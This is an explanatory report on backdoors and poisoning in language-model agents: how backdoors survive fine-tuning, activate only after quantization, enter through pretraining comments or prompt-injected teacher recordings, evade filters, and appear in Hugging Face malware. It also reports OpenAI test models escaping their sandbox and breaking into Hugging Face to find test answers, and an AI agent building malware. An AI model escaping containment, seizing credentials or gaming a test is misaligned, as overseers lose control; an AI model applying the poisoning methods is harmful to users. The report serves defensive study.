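Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that clean fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. They put a backdoor that steals credentials into three coding models, then trained the models as a developer might, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 clean recordings and then using reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rate after each stage. In the "prepared" versions, the attacker trained the backdoor further before release to make it last.

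| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% |
| 3B, prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% |
| 7B, prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% |
| 30B, prepared | 37% | 36% |

All three ordinary backdoors started at 100%, so fine-tuning removed most of their effect. Fine-tuning may have worked better here than on tau-Bench because it involved more updates to the weights. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000, while the largest clean run on tau-Bench had only about 300, judging by its published settings. They also used clean data from the same kind of coding tasks as the attack, whereas most of the clean examples for tau-Bench were general tool calls.

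The preparation relies on a simple piece of mathematics. Let *B*(*θ*) measure how badly a model with weights *θ* carries out the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. Let *b* be the gradient of *B*, the direction in which *B* rises fastest, and *g* the same for the developer's clean task. A clean update moves the weights a small distance *η* against *g*, and to a first approximation:

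*B*(*θ* − *ηg*) ≈ *B*(*θ*) − *η*(*b* · *g*)

If *b* and *g* point in opposing directions, their product is negative and every clean update weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the update leaves the backdoor unchanged. An attacker can therefore help a backdoor survive by making it stronger initially or by finding weights at which it conflicts less with ordinary training. Zhan and colleagues did both without access to the developer's data.

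A remaining success rate of 7–20% is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, a backdoor that fires 20% of the time has an 89% chance of firing at least once in ten invoices, and one that fires 7% of the time has a 52% chance.

The 30B model solved 34% of the tasks on a bug-fixing benchmark before the attack and less than 7% afterwards. Few developers would build a product on a model that had lost most of its ability, so this version shows that a backdoor can persist in a larger model but not that it can go unnoticed there.

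#### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Developers can't train a model to ignore a trigger they don't know. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) tests an indirect method on Qwen3-8B. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

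In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor by itself erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's payload instead of the attacker's. The next step, removing the second backdoor, was much more effective. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

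This result is promising, but the attackers in these experiments did not try to resist the treatment. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. Installing a new backdoor erased only about 36% of the old ones, though the second step again removed most of the rest. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in one cleaned model's internal calculations, even though the model no longer acted on it. It is unclear whether later training could revive such a backdoor.

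### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Most people who run a model at home use a quantized (compressed) version. A 9-billion-parameter model takes about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many different full-precision models become the same compressed model. An attacker can use this to publish a model that is harmless until someone compresses it.

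In the simplest kind of quantization, the allowed values are multiples of a step size *s*:

*Q*(*w*) = *s* · round(*w*/*s*)

With *s* = 0.1, the weights 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. More generally, every weight between *Q*(*w*) − *s*/2 and *Q*(*w*) + *s*/2 gives the same result. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a malicious model.
2. They work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
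3. They train the model to behave well again, and keep every weight within its range.

If the repair succeeds, the published model passes its tests at full precision, but rounding its weights restores the malicious model exactly.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) introduced an attack on language models in which compressing the published weights to lower precision triggers the backdoor. One of the paper's models wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after compression. The requests were ordinary ones, with no special trigger in the prompt.

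That version of the attack needs a compression method that rounds each weight by a fixed rule. In GGUF files, the most popular methods choose one step size for a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) worked around this by estimating ranges within which the weights could change, usually without altering the compressed result. Their attack worked on three models and nine types of GGUF compression. The largest gap between the full-precision and compressed versions was 88.7 percentage points for insecure code and 85.0 for inserting content of the attacker's choice.

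The previous section covered strangers who alter a model while compressing it. Here, the volunteer who makes the GGUF file can be honest. Even if the bookkeeping firm downloaded the full-precision model, tested it and compressed it itself, the compression would activate the backdoor.

#### Compressed agents

An agent is harder to attack this way because it must produce tool calls in an exact format. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) first applied the earlier method unchanged to an agent. The compressed model misbehaved as intended but made about five calls where one was needed, which would make it useless to both its owner and the attacker. They then limited the changes to parts of the model that seemed less important for formatting calls.

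The new method produced backdoors in six models of 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. At full precision, the attack never succeeded, even with the trigger present. After compression, it succeeded in 76–100% of trials, counting only the compression format that worked best for the attacker on each model and task. Most of the models kept nearly all of their normal ability.

This attack works only if the model is compressed and the agent encounters a trigger. In a banking test, the trigger was in a memo that the agent read. The compressed agent copied secret account information into an outgoing transaction in every attempt. The full-precision agent never did so in 100 attempts, although both versions loaded the same file from disk.

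The attack's success depends on the compression method. It worked 87% of the time with AWQ and never with GPTQ, in which the rounding of each weight depends on the others. The two techniques seem compatible, but Liu and Yan did not test GGUF, the format that most local users run, and Egashira and colleagues did not attack tool calls.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, found similar variation in two small translation models. Their attack made a model confuse friendly and hostile forces in military messages in up to 85% of cases after compression, but in none at full precision. The effect differed between models and between compression methods with the same number of bits, so an outside attacker who doesn't know how the victim will compress the model can't be sure the backdoor will work.

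A newer variant is meant to remove that uncertainty. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes only an *adapter*, a small file of changes that users add to a model they already have. The attacker doesn't alter the model and doesn't know how the victim will compress it. Someone who downloads the base model from a trustworthy company could still be at risk if they get the adapter from somebody else.

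### Small models and sandboxes

Researchers built every backdoored model in these studies, chose the triggers, wrote the payloads and ran the agents in isolated test environments. The results therefore show what an attacker could do, but don't measure how often anyone has done it.

The models were also small. Most had fewer than 10 billion parameters and the largest had 32 billion, while the strongest open-weight models are many times larger. Success rates did not fall with model size in the shop experiment, but the 30B coding model lost most of its ability when Zhan and colleagues poisoned it. These results don't show how difficult it would be to poison a leading model without visible damage. Attacking the small models took little hardware. Syros and colleagues planted each backdoor with a single data-centre graphics processor, and used four for the reinforcement learning.

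The test environments made some things easier for the attacker. Syros and colleagues removed most of Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to keep the agents simple, and they did not study cases where a person steps in during the task. One of the three attacks that Liu and Yan tested makes the agent call a tool with a particular name, so a real attacker would have to guess that the victim's agent has that tool. That is easy to guess for a coding agent, which almost always has a command line. A thief who wanted to redirect the bookkeeping firm's payments would need to know more about how its agent pays a bill.

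## Can outsiders poison a model whose developer is honest?

Yes, outsiders have done this in experiments. Developers train their models on text that other people wrote, and someone who gets the right text into the training data can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. Unlike the malicious publishers in the previous section, the developer releases the model in good faith, so checking where the file came from won't reveal the backdoor.

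Poisoning by outsiders threatens remote models as much as local ones, because the companies that sell access to closed models also train on public web pages. The bookkeeping firm can't avoid it by switching between local and remote models.

### How a stranger's text reaches the weights

Most of a model's knowledge comes from *pretraining*, in which the developer trains it to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. In *post-training*, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Outsiders can reach pretraining more easily because anyone can publish a web page.

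An attacker still has to get the page into the collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated two ways to do this. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change its content. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular image dataset. The second method exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copies each article at a predictable time, so an attacker can edit the article just before then.

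In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six added the integrity checks they recommended. These checks let a developer detect content that has changed since the dataset was compiled.

Comment sections offer a broader route, since the attacker doesn't have to own or edit any page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would survive the trip into a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and multiplied three probabilities:

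P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to try about 6,300 (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)), which a program that posts automatically could easily do.

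These figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues looked for signs of comment software on each page, but some of those sites require a login or block spam. The researchers also simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. They used the filters of only one open project, Dolma 3, and a commercial developer's filters could be stricter or looser.

### 250 documents at every size

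*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

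With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size. With 100, it didn't work. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was tiny:

(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

If an attacker still needs only 250 poisoned documents as models grow, larger models become easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places where the attacker could leave those documents. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

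Gibberish would stop the bookkeeping agent from working, but it wouldn't move any money. Souly and colleagues also tested for gibberish during pretraining, and didn't follow it with realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They name agents that take malicious actions as a subject for future work.

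### An agent that runs a stranger's script

Hu and colleagues studied that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-architecture models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 short documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning.

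The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The model only has to learn this one fixed command, because the attacker can change what the command does at any time by replacing the script.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on certain companies' machines. For the bookkeeping firm, the equivalent might be a folder named after a popular accounting program, which would work as a trigger without the attacker sending the firm anything.

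The table gives the success rates after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs. The researchers gave each model about 1,000 requests per trigger and sampled 32 replies to each.

| Model | File path, any of 32 replies | File path, single reply | Rare string, any of 32 replies | Rare string, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
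| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, count a request as a success for the attacker if any of the 32 replies contained the command. This can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each reply had an independent chance *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

With *p* = 8%, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent replies is already 93%. The 4B model's rate per reply to requests with the file path was much higher, at 50.9%. If the replies had been independent, nearly every request would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but about 7% never did. The successes therefore cluster in certain requests and training runs. The rare string shows the same clustering. A 1.8% chance per reply would give 44% over 32 independent replies, but the researchers measured 10.5%.

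Hu and colleagues justify counting this way because a deployed agent meets its trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker with thousands of potential victims, but the single-reply figures are more relevant to a single firm that wants to know what will happen the next time its agent sees the trigger.

The file path may also have worked better than the rare string partly because of the requests used to test it. In the file-path tests, users asked for help setting up software, and the paper's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. In the rare-string tests, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The poisoned models almost never produced the payload on ordinary command-line tasks without a trigger, but the researchers did not test them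 on setup requests with a different path. It is therefore unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the path itself. Models trained without poison never produced the command on any request.

#### What post-training did

Fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Before post-training, the 4B model produced the command in at least one of 32 replies for 30% of the file-path requests. After fine-tuning, it did so for 92%, probably because it had learned the format agents use to receive requests and write commands. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed that rate. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, so an honest developer would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

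The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. When they imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the file-path attack succeeded for only 3.2% of requests at 4B. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, as technical notes or forum answers do. The researchers suggest that post-training easily overwrites a learned way of replying but leaves a learned "fact" intact. Documents that state the connection as a fact also look more like the rest of the web, which helps the attacker.

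In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training had the opposite effect and switched off a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The two experiments drew their preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to be harmless. That training is directly relevant to whether a model complies with a harmful request, but has little to do with which command it uses to set up a server. Post-training may therefore remove a backdoor if it happens to cover the same behaviour, and miss it otherwise.

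### Why 250 documents did not work on the agents

Hu and colleagues also trained models with much less poison. The results look very different from those of Souly and colleagues:

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6B to 13B | 0.6B to 4B |
| What the trigger causes | Random text | A command that runs the attacker's script |
| When they tested it | During pretraining | After clean post-training |
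| 250 documents | Worked at every size | No successes in any of five models |
| 2,500 documents | Not tested | At most 1.4% of requests, in any of 32 replies |
| About 500,000 documents | Not tested | 92.7% (file path) or 10.5% (rare string) at 4B |

The 1.4% comes from one 4B model with the rare-string trigger. Its rate for a single reply was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. A second 4B model, trained with 50,000 poisoned documents, had a slightly lower rate than the first model's 1.4%, at 0.8%, so the differences at this level are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues are right that the backdoor survived, since the same requests without the trigger never produced the command. But it was so weak that an attacker would need many victims to benefit from it.

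The difference between the two studies is plausible because running the attacker's script is harder than producing gibberish. The model has to recall an exact web address, put it in a working command, and still do this after being taught how a helpful agent behaves. The claim that 250 documents are enough to poison any model holds for one simple behaviour but has not been shown for agents.

### A poisoned page in the training exercises

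An outsider can also influence post-training. To train small agents cheaply, developers often have a larger "teacher" model browse websites and use tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a smaller "student" on the recordings. If the teacher visits a page an attacker controls, the attacker can influence the recordings without access to the developer's data.

Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. It works as follows:

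1. The attacker hides a prompt injection in a web page or in the output of a tool. It asks the agent to send private data to an outside server.
2. The teacher obeys the injection, finishes its task, and leaves a recording that contains both.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student on this recording along with thousands of clean ones.
4. When the student later meets the same injection, it has already learned to obey.

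The poisoned data made up 200 of the 4,000 recordings from tau-Bench's simulated online shop and 1,242 of about 54,000 recorded steps from WebArena's web-browsing tasks. The table compares the student models before and after fine-tuning.

| | Attack success before | Attack success after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-Bench | 17% | 100% | 23% | 44% |
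| WebArena | 41% | 92% | 1% | 16% |

This differs somewhat from the hidden backdoor of the previous section, because the trigger is the prompt injection itself, which is in plain view. The untrained students already obeyed the injected instruction fairly often, and the attack makes them obey it reliably. A prompt injection that worked on one bookkeeping agent in six would work on all of them, and the developer would see an agent that had become much better at its job.

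A visible instruction should be easier to filter out of the recordings, and sometimes it was. The best of four safety filters flagged 69% of the poisoned WebArena steps and no clean ones. Removing the flagged steps would leave more than 370 poisoned ones. That is enough for the direct attack on WebArena to have some effect, but fewer than the 454 with which it almost always succeeded. The filter could therefore have weakened the attack considerably, but the researchers did not test this by training a student on the filtered data. On tau-Bench, the most sensitive filter caught only 21% of the poisoned recordings. It also flagged half of the harmless ones, largely because shop conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

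### From 4 billion parameters to the strongest models

The leading models are many times larger than any in these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack became more successful with each increase in size. But the experiments covered only three sizes, and results varied a lot between training runs. With the file path, the success rate, counting a success in any of 32 replies, ranged from 24% to 84% for the 1.7B models and from 88% to 97% for the 4B models, which were clearly more vulnerable. With the rare string, the ranges for the two sizes overlap.

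Some of their smaller experiments also suggest that more clean text dilutes this kind of backdoor, contrary to what Souly and colleagues found for gibberish. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the command for 21% of requests, while the 4B model trained on 100 billion did so for 0.8%. Each was a single run, so the result may not hold up.

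The number of comments an attacker must post depends heavily on whether poisoning takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose a leading developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If the attacker needs a fixed number, about 500,000 documents would still be enough. At the survival rate estimated by Graf and colleagues, that means roughly 13 million comments on pages that accept them, which would be a large spam campaign. If the attacker needs a fixed share of 0.1%, the number rises to 50 million documents and well over a billion comments, which would be hard to hide.

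Graf and colleagues found a different trend with model size. Their poison made models favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger. When it made up 0.1% of the text, it shifted preferences by about 19 to 21 percentage points in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, 7 points of this shift remained in the smallest model and less than 3 in the largest. The results could disagree because ordinary fine-tuning may disturb a preference between two aircraft makers, while clean data never contains a secret trigger. Nobody has run both attacks on the same models to check.

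Many leading developers also add a training stage between pretraining and post-training that emphasises high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues don't know how it would affect a backdoor. Commercial post-training is longer than theirs and covers far more agent tasks than the 200 exercises in their reinforcement learning. The safest conclusion is that outsiders can plausibly poison a leading model, but the success rate at 4B parameters is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on such a model.

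### What filtering can and cannot remove

An imperfect filter can still be useful. If an attack needs *N* documents and the filter removes a fraction *r* of the poison, the attacker has to get *N*/(1 − *r*) documents as far as the filter. If the filter removes 90%, the attacker needs ten times as many documents. The experiments with less poison give a rough idea of the benefit for agents. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the text to 0.01% reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0.8%. The tenfold increase is much less of an obstacle when an attack needs only 250 documents, because the attacker then has to supply only 2,500.

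Most existing filters look for poor writing, spam or the wrong language, so they miss well-written lies. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find text that strangers added. These measures rely on the source of the text instead of its content, so they would also work on poison that reads like ordinary technical writing. The developer would lose some useful material, such as the answers on help forums.

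Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The most effective documents in the agent experiment were also written as claims, so rewriting might preserve them too.

Filtering is harder for fine-tuning data, where a few bad examples can be enough. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned examples looked like normal, relevant questions and answers. Most of the filters found none of them, and the best missed more than half.

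*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that filters could not stop even with information about how it worked. In one example, a teacher model told to love the United Kingdom wrote short answers to unrelated questions. The researchers deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country, yet models trained on the rest still came to favour it. The attack survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. However, its success depended on the share of poisoned data, and the datasets were entirely poisoned except in tests of smaller shares. This makes the attack possible for a company that sells training data, but not for a stranger leaving comments. The attack also changed the models' opinions, not their tool calls.

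Developers might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* how this can fail. They trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers 7% of the time, about as often as before this training. When they added clean examples without the instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% with the instruction present.

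Every example in the poisoned data contained the instruction, so that data alone gave the model no basis for linking the bad behaviour to the instruction. The clean examples included similar tasks without it, and the model learned from them that the instruction made the difference. The models were small and the researchers built the datasets for this purpose, but the result means that two datasets can each pass a test separately and still produce a backdoor when a developer combines them.

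## How often have published models turned out to be malicious?

Only a small share of published models have turned out to be malicious. A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious ones. In most other known cases, attackers gave a well-known model's name to a repository that contained malware and often no working model. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden backdoor in the weights of a widely used model, but the scan could not have detected such a backdoor.

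### Five models in 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün ran the scan on November 26 for Malspark, a security project. It looked for chat templates that add hidden instructions and for programs hidden in the unread bytes of GGUF files. All five malicious repositories contained GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310, which gives a rate of:

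5 ÷ 226,310 ≈ 1 in 45,000

Two accounts had published the five models:

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 2 | 3, with identical files |
| Published | November 22 and 24 | November 21 and 22 |
| Intended victim | A person who runs commands the model suggests | An agent with a command line |
| Downloads by November 27 | 1,946 | 482 |

Mir2k's models, described earlier, have a Windows program at the end of the file and a template that makes the model print the command to start it. The account added that instruction to the templates only on November 26, so a user who read one before then would have found nothing wrong with it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the program steals passwords saved in the browser, records keystrokes, lets the attacker control the computer, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is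 idle.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected to be released soon. The attacker presumably meant to fill the repositories when the real models came out and people started searching for them.

The timdedid models targeted agents. If the user's message contained a certain very common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script from a website and run it. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

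Fogel and colleagues had already tested this attack in the laboratory, where Qwen3-8B usually failed to carry it out. The timdedid models were a much smaller version of Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, so the attack may have failed often. But the phrase was so common that an agent could easily encounter it several times a day.

### What the rate leaves out

The average risk of 1 in 45,000 applies only to someone who picks a GGUF repository at random. All five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their training to refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Five in 6,500 is about 1 in 1,300, roughly 35 times the average. This estimate is crude because the count is four months older than the scan and isn't limited to GGUF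 files. Still, a person looking for uncensored models from unknown accounts probably runs a far higher risk than one who downloads a popular model from its developer.

The scan also counted only what was online on one day. If attackers publish *λ* malicious models a week and each stays online for *T* weeks, the number online at any time is on average:

*N* = *λT*

If five such models were online at any time and each lasted a week, attackers would be publishing about 260 a year. That figure is only an illustration, because both campaigns began in the same week, which may have been unusual. All five models were less than a week old, so either malicious models of this kind usually disappear within days or attackers had only just begun to use the method.

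The rate is a lower bound because the scan was not designed to find backdoors in weights and covered only one hub. After Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, Faisal reported that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library.

The published victim count is an upper limit. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The total had reached 2,807 by November 28. Many of those downloads did no harm. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that prompts the user to start it. Later downloaders still had to run the command, and the timdedid attack needed an agent that could run commands. No public count of infected computers exists.

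### Malware under a model's name

Other attackers in 2026 skipped the work of hiding malware in a functioning model. They published a program under a name that people would recognise:

| Reported | Imitated model | Repositories | Downloads counted | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Qwen2 | 1 | 108 | Unknown |
| May | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 1, plus 6 with similar code | About 244,000 for the main one, probably inflated | Unknown |
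| October | Small Qwen2 test models | 31 | More than 32,000 | About $5,000 in mined cryptocurrency |
| November | Llama 3.2 and Mistral | 13, of which 2 posed as models | Unknown | No outside victim found |

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the crude fake from March, a single 10.2-kilobyte file that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The smallest real Qwen2 is about a gigabyte, so anyone who checked the file size could have noticed the problem.

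The fake from May was more convincing. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers copied OpenAI's description of the real model almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Researchers suspect that the attackers inflated these numbers, which would have helped the fake look legitimate.

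#### Miners on rented graphics processors

In October, the company Pluto Security found the largest group of fakes. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that seven accounts published the 31 repositories, starting in September. The attackers wanted servers with graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency. They relied on the `trust_remote_code` setting described earlier, so they did not need to find a software flaw.

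The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model. Its script installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and deleted any competing miners it found. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control. A later one could break out of a *container*, the isolated environment in which many companies run software, and take over the server hosting it.

The visible profits were small for so many downloads. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. One possible reason for the small profits is that developers' automated tests often download a tiny model repeatedly, which raises the count. Another is that the setting that allows custom code is off by default,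 so many downloads would have done nothing.

The campaign continued after Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the first accounts in response to complaints. Another 19 repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the most popular fake was still online under a different account when Antipov wrote at the end of October.

#### An attack that an AI agent built

In November, the security company JFrog reported a malware campaign on Hugging Face that an AI agent seems to have built, uploaded and tested (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The agent was ARTEX, a cyberattack tool that used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog does not know who was directing it.

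On November 24, the agent published a fake Llama model whose code collected passwords and keys from the computer that loaded it and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers might miss this, since its machines connect to Hugging Face all the time.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the fake on its own machine. The code worked, publishing the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake, which had no weights and searched for files and settings that probably belonged to one particular company's system.

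Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's data had reached the attacker. Nine of the repositories held malformed test files and two were for storing stolen data, so counting all 13 as malicious would overstate the size of the campaign several times over. The Malspark scan took place two days later and therefore included none of them.

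The campaign failed, partly because the agent made a mistake. But it suggests that publishing fakes is becoming easier, because an agent can build one, test it and try again under another name within an afternoon.

#### A rate 600 times higher

Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, gives a much larger estimate. It had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of the models, or nearly 600 times the Malspark rate.

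The two figures measure different things. A file can be unsafe because its format lets it run a program when loaded, even if that program is harmless. Malspark counted only models that someone had evidently built to attack people. The 1.3% is best read as the share of models that deserve a closer look, and the share that would harm a user is probably far smaller.

### Original developers and people who use their names

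None of these malicious files came from the company that trained the model. The attackers were outsiders who used names like Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OpenAI to attract downloads. If the bookkeeping firm had downloaded its model only from the developer's own account, it would have avoided every attack described so far in this section.

That rule can be hard to follow because volunteers make most of the compressed versions that people run at home, and some developers publish none of their own.

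An account name can also change hands after a developer deletes or transfers the account. Someone else can then register the old name and publish a different model at the same address. Software that fetches the model by name will download the new one, even if the firm using the software has changed nothing. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied this problem, reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and considers it a continuing threat to anyone who identifies models by name alone.

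Uncensored models are harder to check for tampering because their publishers openly alter the weights, which is why people download them. Comparing such a copy with the developer's file would show that the weights differ, but not whether any of the changes added a backdoor. No one has reported such a backdoor, but Mir2k's choice of bait shows that attackers know how popular these models are.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

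Downloading from the right account helps only if the hub delivers the file that the developer uploaded. In July 2026, an intruder gained enough access to Hugging Face's systems to raise doubt about whether it did. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it had been testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

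They were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what they reached from what they changed:

| | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Customer data | Five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test |
| Internal systems | One database, several production clusters and a small set of code repositories |
| Credentials | Service passwords and keys, including one stored item that held 136 keys |
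| Permission to make changes | Obtained |
| Unauthorised changes to released software | None found |

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face also reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It checked its published software packages and found them clean.

This is fairly good evidence that the hosted models are intact. OpenAI's models were looking for test answers, and an altered copy of Qwen would not have helped them. Hugging Face also had more than 17,000 recorded actions to help it reconstruct what they did. But the disclosure does not mention comparing every hosted file with the developer's original, which would be stronger support than "no evidence of tampering."

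In this incident, the models got permission to make changes while looking for something else. A criminal with the same access could have replaced a popular model's template or weights under the developer's real name. Users who followed the advice to download from the official account would then have received the altered file.

### Backdoors in the weights of popular models

News reports often call a model "backdoored" when its file contains a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Researchers have found many such files on Hugging Face since at least 2024. The programs are ordinary malware, unrelated to what the model has learned.

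In the experiments described earlier, researchers planted backdoors in the weights themselves. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a hidden backdoor of this kind in a widely used model, whether from the original developer or from someone who re-uploaded it.

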